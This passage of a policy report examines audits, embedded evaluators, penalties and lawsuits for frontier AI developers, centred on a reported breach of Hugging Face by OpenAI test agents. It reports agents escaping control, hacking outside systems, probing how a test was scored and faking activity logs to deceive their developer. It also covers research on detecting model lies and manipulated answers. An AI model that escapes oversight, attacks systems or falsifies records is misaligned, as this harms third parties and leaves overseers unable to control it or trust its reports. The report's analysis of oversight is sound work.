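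The clause gave the auditor access to everything the developer had produced to comply with the act, and to any other materials reasonably necessary for the audit. It required the auditor to have at least one expert in corporate compliance and one in the technical safety of AI models, and to send the Attorney General a high-level summary within 30 days of finishing the audit. The developer had to keep the full report for five years. The summaries were exempt from the public records law, so the public would have seen only anonymised information in a yearly report. But the Attorney General would have had a regular source of leads, and would have known that there was a fuller report to subpoena.

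The Assembly's floor analysis of September 2025 lists the removal of the audit duty among the bill's recent amendments but gives no reason. At a hearing on 11 September, transcribed by CalMatters, Wiener said the amendments followed intensive work with stakeholders, "including the administration". Adam Billen of Encode, a sponsor of the bill, also described negotiations with the governor's office. Nobody at the hearing mentioned audits, so it is unclear who wanted the audit duty removed.

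The vetoed SB 1047 would also have required yearly audits, according to Mission Local. New York, like California, seems to have dropped an audit requirement. The committee's July 2025 analysis said the RAISE Act, then awaiting the governor's decision, required independent audits, and called this arguably the most significant difference between the two bills. But Latham & Watkins finds no equivalent of Illinois's audit duty in either state's current law.

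### Illinois's yearly audits

From 1 January 2028, Illinois's SB 315 requires a large frontier developer to retain an independent third party to audit its compliance, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from relying on developers' own accounts to verifying them. The developer chooses the auditor and presumably pays for the audit. According to the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the act also regulates the auditor's access and how the results must be reported, retained and published. The public should therefore see more than it would have under California's dropped clause.

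Illinois's duty to have a framework also begins on 1 January 2028, so on that day an auditor would have no past year of compliance with Illinois law to examine. A report covering a full year may not appear until 2029. A developer could commission an earlier audit against the framework it already publishes for California, but Illinois does not require one.

Illinois's audits could help California enforce its own law. A developer that sells the same models in both states will probably use one framework for both. If an Illinois auditor finds that the developer skipped a promised test, California's Attorney General has a reason to subpoena the test records.

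### California's new laws on auditors

The two California laws of September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, deal with the people who check AI companies, but neither appears to require frontier developers to be audited.

As Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, SB 813 would have the state designate private bodies, called independent verification organisations, that set their own safety requirements and certify the AI models of developers that chose to take part. This resembles product certification more than a compliance audit, because models would be checked against the organisation's own requirements and not the developer's framework. A voluntary scheme like this depends on fees from the companies it checks, so verifiers might compete by being lenient unless the state is willing to withdraw a designation. Developers would want to advertise their certificates but would have less reason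 to publish the evidence behind them.

AB 1405, by Bauer-Kahan, creates a register of AI auditors. As introduced, it would have had auditors enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report an auditor's misconduct. The contract or law behind each audit, not the register, determines what the auditor examines, who pays and who reads the report. But the register could ease the shortage of recognised auditors that led the committee to choose 2030, which would give legislators less reason to wait as long if they revived the dropped clause.

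### The inquiry into the Hugging Face breach

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI voluntarily let researchers from METR and Redwood investigate how its agents had behaved. Their inquiry is the best example of what outsiders can learn inside a frontier developer.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) summarises the terms of the audit. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, working on seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved, presumably the deactivated prototype, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

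The inquiry covered only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI has acknowledged noticing irregular activity in May. Mission Local reports that the researchers also agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how effective its safeguards had been, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated the incident and fixed the problem.

OpenAI and the researchers had planned for two days on site. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, the inquiry grew to six days over three visits, and the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files exchanged by the agents. To see everything in six days, three people would each have had to read almost 3,900 items a day.

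The inquiry found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored, and less to steal the answers. The inquiry also uncovered the faked activity logs, which are the best public evidence that the models deceived OpenAI. The researchers needed the records to establish what the agents did in July, because querying the model afterwards could not have shown it.

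The inquiry could not establish whether OpenAI had complied with its framework, because the researchers had agreed to leave out safeguards, security and OpenAI's response, which a compliance auditor would have had to examine. Calvin, of Encode, told Mission Local that the researchers' report did a good job but hardly discussed OpenAI's organisational failures. The clause California dropped would have barred OpenAI from denying an auditor access to material reasonably necessary to judge its compliance.

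METR and Redwood changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said the comments had not otherwise led them to remove anything important to their conclusions. They also acknowledged that some of their drafting and redaction decisions reflected a concern that developers might stop inviting outside evaluators after serious incidents. This points to a weakness of voluntary inquiries. An auditor under a legal mandate may also want to be hired again, but the developer cannot respond to a harsh report by skipping the next year's audit.

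The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required developers to disclose more about terms like these. Their transparency reports would have had to state how much access outside assessors got before release, whether the assessors were independent, and any limits on their work or on what they could tell the public or officials. The enacted law requires only a summary of the extent of third-party involvement. The July provision applied to assessments before release and would not have covered an inquiry into an incident, but legislators could easily extend it to one.

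### How much access an auditor needs

Developers often resist giving outsiders access to a model's internals. Goyal and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, tested whether more data or computing power could make up for limited access.

The researchers simulated each audit with a probe, a small neural network trained to give the auditor's answer. They varied the auditor's access, data and computing power together. Access ranged from the model's final output to its hidden layers, the intermediate steps of its calculation. Data was the number of queries or transcripts the probe could use, and computing power was the size of the probe. For each combination, they trained the probe 64 times and measured how well it did on cases it had not seen.

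The probe's first task was to estimate the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The second was to detect whether a developer had answered the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. The third was to detect whether a language model was lying.

In the results table, the score for the second and third tasks is the chance that the probe rates a random dishonest response as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

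| Task | Models audited | More access | More data | Larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | Cuts the error by 0.01 to 0.03 | Cuts the error by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes | Cuts the error by 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Detecting manipulated answers | 1,500 small classifiers | Raises the score from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | Helps up to about 100 queries, mainly with access to internals | Little effect beyond the smallest probes |
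| Detecting lies | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | First hidden layer adds 0.13; each further one 0.01 or less | Adds 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | Adds at most 0.035 with the most data |

The fairness result makes sense because the gap is a difference between averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor who already has outputs mostly needs more of them to estimate it well.

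Manipulation, by contrast, is hard to detect from a model's decisions alone. Suppose an auditor sends a lender's model the details of a rejected applicant, and the lender returns the model's answer for a similar applicant who was accepted. A bare "yes" gives the auditor no sign of the switch. This is why the probe did no better than guessing with only the model's decisions, however much data it had. The hidden layers contain traces of the actual input, which a developer would find harder to fake consistently.

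For lies, extra data only partly replaced access. The probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to hidden layers, compared with 0.92 with 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer. But a probe trained on one kind of lie did badly on others. Even with the most data and full access, its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for one kind of lie its score was close to chance on two of the models. More data often made this problem worse, perhaps because the probe learned features peculiar to the lies in its training set.

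These experiments cover only part of what a compliance auditor needs. The small classifiers take five numbers as input, and the researchers knew the right answer in every case, which an auditor of a frontier model would not. "Computing power" here refers to the size of the probe, which had at most 200,000 parameters, and not to the computation needed to run a frontier model through long hacking tasks. The small effect of a larger probe therefore does not show that auditors can work with little computing power. The charts show the best of the 64 runs for each combination, so a typical auditor would do worse.

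A compliance auditor also needs the company's dated records, which no number of queries to the model can replace. Goyal and colleagues say their method could be extended to documents and logs, but they did not test this.

The manipulation result is still relevant to compliance because an auditor has to know that the model a company provides for testing is the one it sells, and the outputs alone may not show this. Comparing cryptographic hashes of the two sets of weights would probably be simpler than training a probe, provided the auditor could check that the hashes came from the right files.

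### Planning a compliance review

Homewood and colleagues (2025), in *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, set out six decisions that a company or legislator has to make:

1. who carries out the review;
2. what information the reviewer can use;
3. how the reviewer assesses compliance;
4. what outsiders learn about the result;
5. how the findings affect the development and release of models;
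6. when reviews take place.

For each decision they suggest a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive approach, and a company can choose different levels for different decisions. California's dropped clause, for instance, combined an ambitious approach to information with a modest one to disclosure, since the public would have seen only anonymised results. It also barely addressed the fifth decision. Even if an auditor had found serious violations in January, the clause itself would not have stopped the developer from releasing another model in February.

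An audit's depth also matters. Accountants distinguish between limited assurance, where they report that they saw nothing to suggest a problem, and reasonable assurance, where they do more work and state a positive conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar scale for AI, with four AI Assurance Levels that run from an audit of limited duration to continuous verification that should hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor.

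The METR and Redwood inquiry would probably fall near the bottom of such a scale, because it was short, OpenAI influenced the questions, and the researchers relied on OpenAI for the transcripts. A law that requires an "independent audit" without saying how thorough it must be could produce reports that look alike but deserve very different amounts of trust. Requiring each auditor to state the level of assurance would take little effort and help readers compare the reports.

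### Evaluators inside the company

In an essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei promised that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company, an arrangement known as embedded evaluation. Altman said the same month that OpenAI would do this too. Later in September, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work.

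Anthropic said the evaluators would have access "comparable to an employee's", according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. They could watch models during training, follow decisions about release and talk to staff. Their tasks include testing models and verifying that Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, so they would do some of a compliance auditor's work. If Anthropic ran a promised test only after releasing a model, an embedded evaluator could notice within days, whereas a yearly auditor might find out ten months later.

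The companies and evaluators then disagreed about publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic appeared to have softened its position in talks with some evaluators.

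Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. If Accenture counts as new, Anthropic could block a report by its first embedded evaluator. OpenAI said it would redact confidential information but did not want to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

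OpenAI had not named its embedded evaluators by mid-October. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still finalising contracts and had dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI dismissed them over how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, evaluators depend on staff who are willing to talk to them, and Balesni says his former colleagues are now afraid to.

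The White House accord of 29 September also commits its signatories to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, but the accord is voluntary and does not specify how to conduct the reviews.

| Arrangement | Who examines | What they examine | Who pays | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53's dropped clause | Independent auditor with compliance and technical experts | Compliance with the framework; passages too unclear to check | Developer hires the auditor | Developer; summary to the Attorney General |
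| Illinois, from 2028 | Independent third party | Compliance with the framework | Developer hires the auditor | Statutory rules on reporting and publication |
| METR and Redwood inquiry | Two nonprofits that OpenAI admitted | Seven agreed questions about the breach | METR says it takes no money from AI companies | Public, after OpenAI's redactions |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluation | Accenture, with others to follow | Models, safeguards and safety commitments | Anthropic, for now | Still under discussion in October |

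Embedded evaluators have no duty to tell the state what they find, and SB 53 gives them little protection if they do. The bill's July 2025 version would have protected firms that assess catastrophic risk by barring developers from using contracts to stop them from reporting a violation to the Attorney General. The enacted law gives special protection only to certain employees of the developer. Restoring the earlier rule would make voluntary evaluation much more useful to an enforcer without giving evaluators any new right of access.

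### Objections to audits

An auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to be lenient if it hopes to keep the client. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in it over five years. Accenture also sells services built on Anthropic's models. Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. Geoffrey Hinton and many other AI researchers signed a public letter saying that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they evaluate. Accenture does not seem to meet that condition.

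Auditors that refuse AI companies' money can still face doubts about their independence. METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, but David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

Companies also pay their own financial auditors. Since 2002, however, US law has required a public board to oversee the auditors of listed companies and barred those auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. Similar rules for AI auditors would help more than small fines. California's dropped clause capped an auditor's penalty at $10,000, too little to deter a firm with a large contract. Developers could also pay into a common fund, with someone else choosing the auditor. Anthropic itself says that the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term.

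**Trade secrets.** Developers reasonably fear that evaluators will pass valuable information to rivals, since someone who has watched one company train a model could help another. Reuters reports that the safeguards under discussion include having company staff observe the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Having staff observe would make it harder for employees to speak freely, and the bar on working at two developers would make good auditors scarcer and prevent them from comparing companies.

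A better approach is to let the auditor see more than the public. An auditor could examine everything relevant, give the state a full report and publish a shorter one. Developers would still argue over the public version, because the details that reveal how a model works may also show how dangerous it is. But the state would know what the developer had removed.

A shortage of qualified firms is a smaller obstacle to compliance audits than to deep technical evaluations. The best-known evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, are small and could not keep up if every company needed a deep technical evaluation of every model. Compliance audits need fewer specialists, because much of the work is checking records against promises. Experienced auditors from other industries could do this with help from a technical expert, as California's clause provided for. There are also few companies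 to audit. If all twelve developers in Zhu's study of frameworks were large enough to need an annual audit, there would be twelve audits a year.

A company that releases a model every three weeks will release about 17 in a year, so an evaluation of one model can soon be out of date. A compliance audit stays useful longer because it covers the company's conduct over the whole audit period. For example, a finding that the company skipped a test in March is still true in December.

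An auditor who examines too few releases can miss skipped tests. Suppose the company skipped its promised tests on 2 of the 17 releases. An auditor who checks 5 releases chosen at random has about a 51% chance of including at least one of the two, and checking 10 raises that to about 85%. With so few releases, the auditor should check them all for basic facts, such as whether a dated test record exists, and sample only for slower work such as reading transcripts.

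A yearly report comes too late to stop a dangerous release. A developer could reduce the delay by giving the auditor its test records at each release. The auditor could then point out any missing tests immediately and save the fuller assessment for the yearly report.

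## Penalties, lawsuits and legal defences

An auditor can report that a developer skipped a promised test, but only a public authority can penalise the developer. California's SB 53 penalises large frontier developers for four failures: failing to publish or file a compliant version of a required document, making a prohibited misleading statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow their own framework. The Attorney General must sue to recover the penalty, which depends on severity and can reach $1 million per violation. A smaller frontier developer that never publishes a transparency report also violates SB 53, but the act sets no penalty for this.

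New York's amended RAISE Act allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. The state's Attorney General brings those cases, as will the Attorney General in Illinois. In the European Union, the Commission imposes fines itself, without having to sue, but it must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider can then challenge the fine in the EU's courts.

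No authority appears to have imposed a penalty under any of the four laws by early December 2026. The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force, and the Commission had only asked questions. California's Attorney General would have to win or settle a lawsuit to obtain a penalty, which would be hard to do without public notice.

### How much a penalty would hurt

In August 2026 press reports put OpenAI's revenue at about $40 billion a year. This is an unaudited run rate, meaning a recent period's revenue scaled up to a full year, and it has probably risen since. At that rate,

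$40,000,000,000 ÷ 525,600 minutes in a year ≈ $76,100 a minute

$1,000,000 ÷ $76,100 ≈ 13 minutes.

California's maximum penalty for one violation equals about 13 minutes of OpenAI's revenue. A 3% EU fine would be $1.2 billion, or about 11 days of revenue. The EU would base an actual fine on the previous year's turnover, which is much lower for a company growing this fast. California would need 1,200 violations at the maximum penalty to reach $1.2 billion.

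Suppose a promised test would delay a release by a week, and each day of delay costs the developer $5 million in sales. Keeping the promise would then cost $35 million. If the developer thinks there is a 20% chance that the state will discover the breach and win the maximum penalty of $1 million for one violation, the expected penalty is $200,000. At the same odds, it would take 175 violations for the expected penalty to equal the lost sales. This comparison leaves out lawyers' fees, lost customers and the chance that legislators respond with stricter rules, all of which probably deter a company of this size more than the penalty does.

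### What counts as one violation

SB 53 does not define what counts as a single violation, so the number of violations can be unclear. Suppose a developer's framework promises two tests before every release, but the developer releases five models and runs both tests on each one 60 days after its release.

| If a violation is | Number | Maximum in California |
|---|---|---|
| A framework not followed | 1 | $1 million |
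| A promise broken | 2 | $2 million |
| A model released in breach | 5 | $5 million |
| A promise broken for one model | 10 | $10 million |
| A day on which one untested model was on sale | 300 | $300 million |

The developer would argue that there was only one violation, because the statute penalises failing to comply with "its own frontier AI framework", which treats the framework as a single thing. The Attorney General could reply that each release was a separate decision to break the framework. That is probably the better argument, since otherwise a developer that had skipped one test could skip all the others without further penalty. Counting by the day is harder to justify, because legislators who want penalties to build up daily usually write that into the law, and SB 53 already accounts for long breaches by tying the amount of the penalty to severity.

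In New York, if violations were counted by model, penalties could reach $13 million, with $1 million for the first release and $3 million for each of the other four. The developer would argue that a violation counts as "later" only if a court has already found an earlier one.

Under other California laws, small penalties per violation can add up to large totals. In 2022 a state appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had set the penalty at $1,250 per violation but counted each deceptive communication separately, for a total of hundreds of thousands of violations. This method is harder to apply under SB 53 because the law penalises a developer that "makes a statement", which suggests counting statements rather than the people who read them.

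### California's case against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face breach and other incidents. He had announced a formal investigation in September, and his office served a subpoena on 30 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

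In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI "thwarted" the investigation, answering his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI denies stonewalling. It says it has briefed his office several times and has found no other incident as severe, Myrow (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*.

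The number of incidents is central to the dispute. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), relying on the complaint, reports that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 cases. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these are cases the company reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. In one case from June, an agent broke into an Australian government portal for health statistics. In another, agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems.

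Bonta calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable". The June break-in seems to support him, but he also writes that OpenAI and others identified the similar attacks only after July. OpenAI could therefore say it did not know about the Australian case when it ran the July test. That would weaken the claim that it ignored a warning but strengthen the claim that it was not monitoring its agents properly.

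The state claims that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law, which bans "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices, by misleading the public about its safety measures and letting agents into other people's systems. It also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares.

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), this would require monitoring systems and secure testing environments. He also wants OpenAI to return money it obtained improperly, give up profits from the alleged violations, and pay $2,500 for each violation. The penalty would apply separately to the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a judge counted 80 incidents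 as 80 violations by each, the total would be $400,000, or about five minutes of OpenAI's revenue. The court orders are the larger threat to OpenAI, unless the judge counts each misleading communication as a violation, as in the Johnson & Johnson case.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appears to "single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the technical reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. Other companies' similar failures would not normally excuse OpenAI, but they could help it argue that its precautions were reasonable by industry standards.

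No court had ruled on the claims by early December, and OpenAI does not appear to have filed a formal response. A defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond after receiving the complaint, so OpenAI's response was probably due no earlier than mid-December.

Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence, could bring out a fuller account of what happened. Bonta could have asked a court to enforce his subpoena instead, but that would not have changed how OpenAI tests its models. If the parties settle early, the public may learn little.

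### SB 53's place in the lawsuit

The complaint's caption cites only the Unfair Competition Law and section 3494 of California's Civil Code, on public nuisance. Bonta's introduction to the complaint does not mention SB 53, the transparency law. The California Department of Justice's press release about the lawsuit, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), opens by accusing OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public, not of breaking SB 53. Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation rather than $1 million, so he is evidently not asking for SB 53's penalty.

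SB 53 could still matter to the unfair-competition claim. A business practice is "unlawful" under unfair-competition law if it breaks almost any other law, so the state could use a breach of SB 53 to prove the claim without suing under SB 53 or citing it in the caption. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If one of those policies was its framework, the same facts could violate both laws.

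There are plausible reasons for not seeking SB 53's penalties. The Office of Emergency Services had said the breach did not meet the reporting threshold, and OpenAI disputes what its framework required. The first court ruling on SB 53 could also narrow the act for every later case.

### What the older laws add

SB 53 provides for penalties but not for court orders, so a developer could pay the penalty and go on testing as before. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a judge can order the developer to stop and hold it in contempt if it disobeys.

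The older laws also have no thresholds for catastrophic risk, computing power or revenue, and the state does not have to show that a model deceived its developer. The Attorney General could probably use the "unlawful" part of the Unfair Competition Law against a smaller developer that published no transparency report, which would partly fill the gap in SB 53's penalties.

Unfair-competition law also lets more people sue, including district attorneys, some city attorneys, and private parties who have lost money or property because of the practice. Hugging Face, for example, might qualify if it spent money responding to the attack.

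Public nuisance is the less certain claim. In 2017 a California appeals court held paint makers liable for a public nuisance because they promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. Bonta similarly stresses that OpenAI tested models "it knew to be dangerous". But lead paint was in many homes, whereas the July attackers reached five customer data sets at Hugging Face, according to the company's account in Xinhua. OpenAI could argue that the attack harmed a few businesses, not the public. The state argues that further escapes could endanger any computer connected to the internet, and that this danger outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. OpenAI could also say that it has already fixed the problem, leaving the court nothing to order. How much the 80 incidents undermine that defence depends on how many came after the new safeguards.

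Other states also rely on older laws. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026 over harm to ChatGPT users. PPC Land (2026) reports that the state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation under laws on deceptive practices, negligence, product liability and nuisance. The Associated Press counts at least eight states with lawsuits over the chatbot. Fifteen states have also demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the Hugging Face breach, according to Myrow.

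### Safety statements as evidence of deception

A published safety statement can be evidence that a company deceived people. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the leading California case, an activist sued Nike over press releases and letters defending working conditions in its suppliers' factories. The state's Supreme Court held that these were commercial speech because Nike was making factual claims about its own business to people who might buy its products. A plaintiff could therefore challenge them as misleading under the state's Unfair Competition Law, even though they were not advertisements.

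OpenAI's statements about monitoring and secure sandboxes are also factual claims about how it runs its business. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "repeatedly assured" users and the public that it had appropriate safeguards throughout development, while it removed protections during experiments and missed signs that agents had escaped. He would have to show that the statements were likely to mislead people, but not that OpenAI intended to mislead anyone or that any customer relied on the statements.

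Logs could disprove a specific statement such as "We monitor all internal agent activity", but "We take safety seriously" is too vague to be proved false. A statement such as "our sandbox has no internet access" might have described the design accurately but been false on the day in question, so the court would have to decide whether readers would take it as a description or as a guarantee. OpenAI could also argue that researchers, not customers, read system cards and frameworks. But businesses choosing a supplier have good reason to read these documents, and OpenAI presumably wants them to be reassured.

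SB 53 exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, but the Unfair Competition Law has no equivalent exemption. OpenAI might argue that legislators meant to protect such statements under other laws too, and California courts do refuse unfair-competition claims over conduct that another law expressly permits. This defence looks weak, because SB 53 exempts the statements only from its own ban and preserves remedies under existing law.

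### Federal preemption

Federal law overrides, or preempts, conflicting state law. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against what his administration regards as excessive state regulation of AI. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department was to identify state laws it considered too burdensome, including any that might compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. Under the order, states could also lose some federal broadband money.

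An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the task force has to persuade a judge that SB 53 conflicts with the Constitution, a federal statute or a valid federal regulation. One argument in the order is that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate commerce in other states. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it rejected a challenge to California's rules on pork sales even though most of the cost fell on farmers in other states. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, but it does not appear to have sued over SB 53.

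A federal agency might try to preempt state laws by regulation. The executive order told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models. Within a week, Bonta and 23 other attorneys general responded by letter to an earlier FCC inquiry, which suggested that the agency might use its powers against state AI laws. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025) calls the inquiry part of a "troubling pattern" of attempts to stop states from protecting their residents. The states have a reasonable case, because Congress gave the FCC authority over communications by wire and radio, which do not include training an AI model.

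Congress could preempt SB 53 outright, so a federal statute is the most serious threat. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Supporters of preemption then tried to add a similar provision to the yearly defence bill. A bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general opposed it, arguing that states must be free to use existing laws and develop new ones (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). Congress left the provision out. The White House has continued to ask for a national law, but as of early December 2026 Congress does not appear to have passed one that displaces SB 53.

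The effect of a preemption statute would depend on its wording. If Congress barred states from regulating how companies develop frontier models, SB 53 would probably be preempted. A claim under the Unfair Competition Law that OpenAI misled its customers would have a better chance of surviving, because that law applies to every business. A court order telling OpenAI how to build its sandboxes would be more vulnerable, because it would work much like a safety regulation. If the federal law also set an equivalent disclosure duty and a federal agency enforced it, the public would lose less.

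### First Amendment objections

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to restrict it, but courts review some business disclosure requirements more leniently. Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision, a state may require a company to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and not unduly burdensome. A model's release date and supported languages easily fit this description, but summaries of catastrophic risk may not, because they involve predictions on which experts disagree.

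Two 2024 decisions by the federal appeals court that covers California show the legal risk for the state. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court blocked parts of a law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it blocked a requirement that companies assess whether their online services might expose children to harmful material. Companies would have given those assessments to the state in confidence, so SB 53's requirement to submit confidential summaries of internal-use risk is not automatically safe from challenge either.

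California can distinguish both cases. The social media companies had to take positions on what other people should be allowed to say, whereas an AI developer under SB 53 describes the safety of its own product and chooses its own thresholds and wording. A developer could answer that some of the risks come from what a model writes, such as instructions for making a weapon, and that the state is again asking about the dangers of speech. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* raises the related question of whether courts will treat ChatGPT as a product or as protected speech.

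A pending case over AB 2013, California's law on disclosing training data, may give an early indication of how courts would treat a challenge to SB 53. xAI sued in December 2025 to stop AB 2013, arguing among other things that it compels speech. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. That refusal is not a final decision, and its reasoning may not carry over to SB 53, because a description of training data is more purely factual than an estimate of catastrophic risk. No developer appears to have brought a similar challenge to SB 53. Anthropic supported the act and OpenAI has asked for it to be stricter, so both would find it hard to claim now that it violates their rights.

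A judge could strike down SB 53's requirement to publish risk summaries but uphold its requirement to report incidents, which mostly concerns events and dates. The ban on misleading statements is even more likely to survive, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech. But if developers no longer had to publish a framework, the Attorney General could enforce only the promises they chose to make.

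## The staff, expertise and money oversight needs

Even if SB 53 survives court challenges, California needs people to read frameworks, follow up on incident reports and prepare cases. The state would also need engineers and computing power to check developers' test results itself.

### California's ten posts

The governor's proposed budget for 2026-27 included ten posts for SB 53. According to the Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) for 28 May, the Office of Emergency Services would get two posts and $618,000 a year. The Department of Justice, which the Attorney General runs, would get eight posts and $2.2 million in the first year, then $2.1 million a year. Assembly Budget Subcommittee No. 6's *2026-27 Assembly Democratic Budget Plan* supported both requests, so the final budget probably included them. The funding was to start on 1 July 2026,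 six months after SB 53 took effect and about a week before the Hugging Face breach.

Under the emergency office's budget item, its two posts are for setting up the channels for incident reports and internal-use summaries. The item does not mention analysing the submissions, though SB 53 requires the office to review developers' incident reports and summarise them each year. In August the office's cybersecurity centre, which runs the portal, was still writing its procedures for serious AI incidents.

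A September 2025 Senate floor analysis of SB 53, hosted by GovBuddy, lists the Attorney General's eight posts as attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries in the Consumer Protection Section, with extra money for outside consultants. The department said it could not do the work without new funding. None of the posts is obviously for someone who can test a frontier model, so the consultants would probably have to do that.

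The department's estimate includes the cost of receiving and reviewing incident reports, so it seems to date from a version of the bill that had developers report incidents to the Attorney General. Legislators then gave that task to the emergency office, but the request for the Department of Justice stayed at eight posts. The department may therefore have more time for investigations than it expected. The analysis gives no estimate for the emergency office.

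The committee's earlier *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026), for 5 March, lists 1,914 posts at the emergency office and 6,093 at the Department of Justice, so the SB 53 teams make up roughly 0.1% of the posts in each. The emergency office was due to get slightly more than it would for SB 53, three posts and $668,000, to help cities and counties plan for evacuating household pets.

Other proposals suggest what more ambitious oversight would cost. The Department of Justice expected to need 28 posts and $7 million a year for SB 69, a separate 2025 bill on building the department's AI expertise. A proposed California ballot measure included a commission to oversee certain frontier AI companies, at an estimated cost of tens of millions of dollars a year. Newsom's November recommendations, which include baseline standards and testing throughout training, would presumably cost closer to what the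 commission would.

### The other overseers

New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services will charge large developers for its costs. It is unclear how many people the office will employ. In 2022 New York also allowed the department to charge virtual-currency companies for supervising them, and the department built a team of several dozen people for that industry.

New York's registration duty will also save the office some work, because it will know whom to charge and whom to call after an incident. California has no such register, so its officials have to work out which companies count as large frontier developers.

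In Illinois, the emergency management agency will collect fees to cover its costs, and private auditors will do much of the checking from 2028. The agency's staffing for this work is unclear, but it has relevant experience overseeing radiation safety and charging the owners of nuclear reactors for emergency preparedness.

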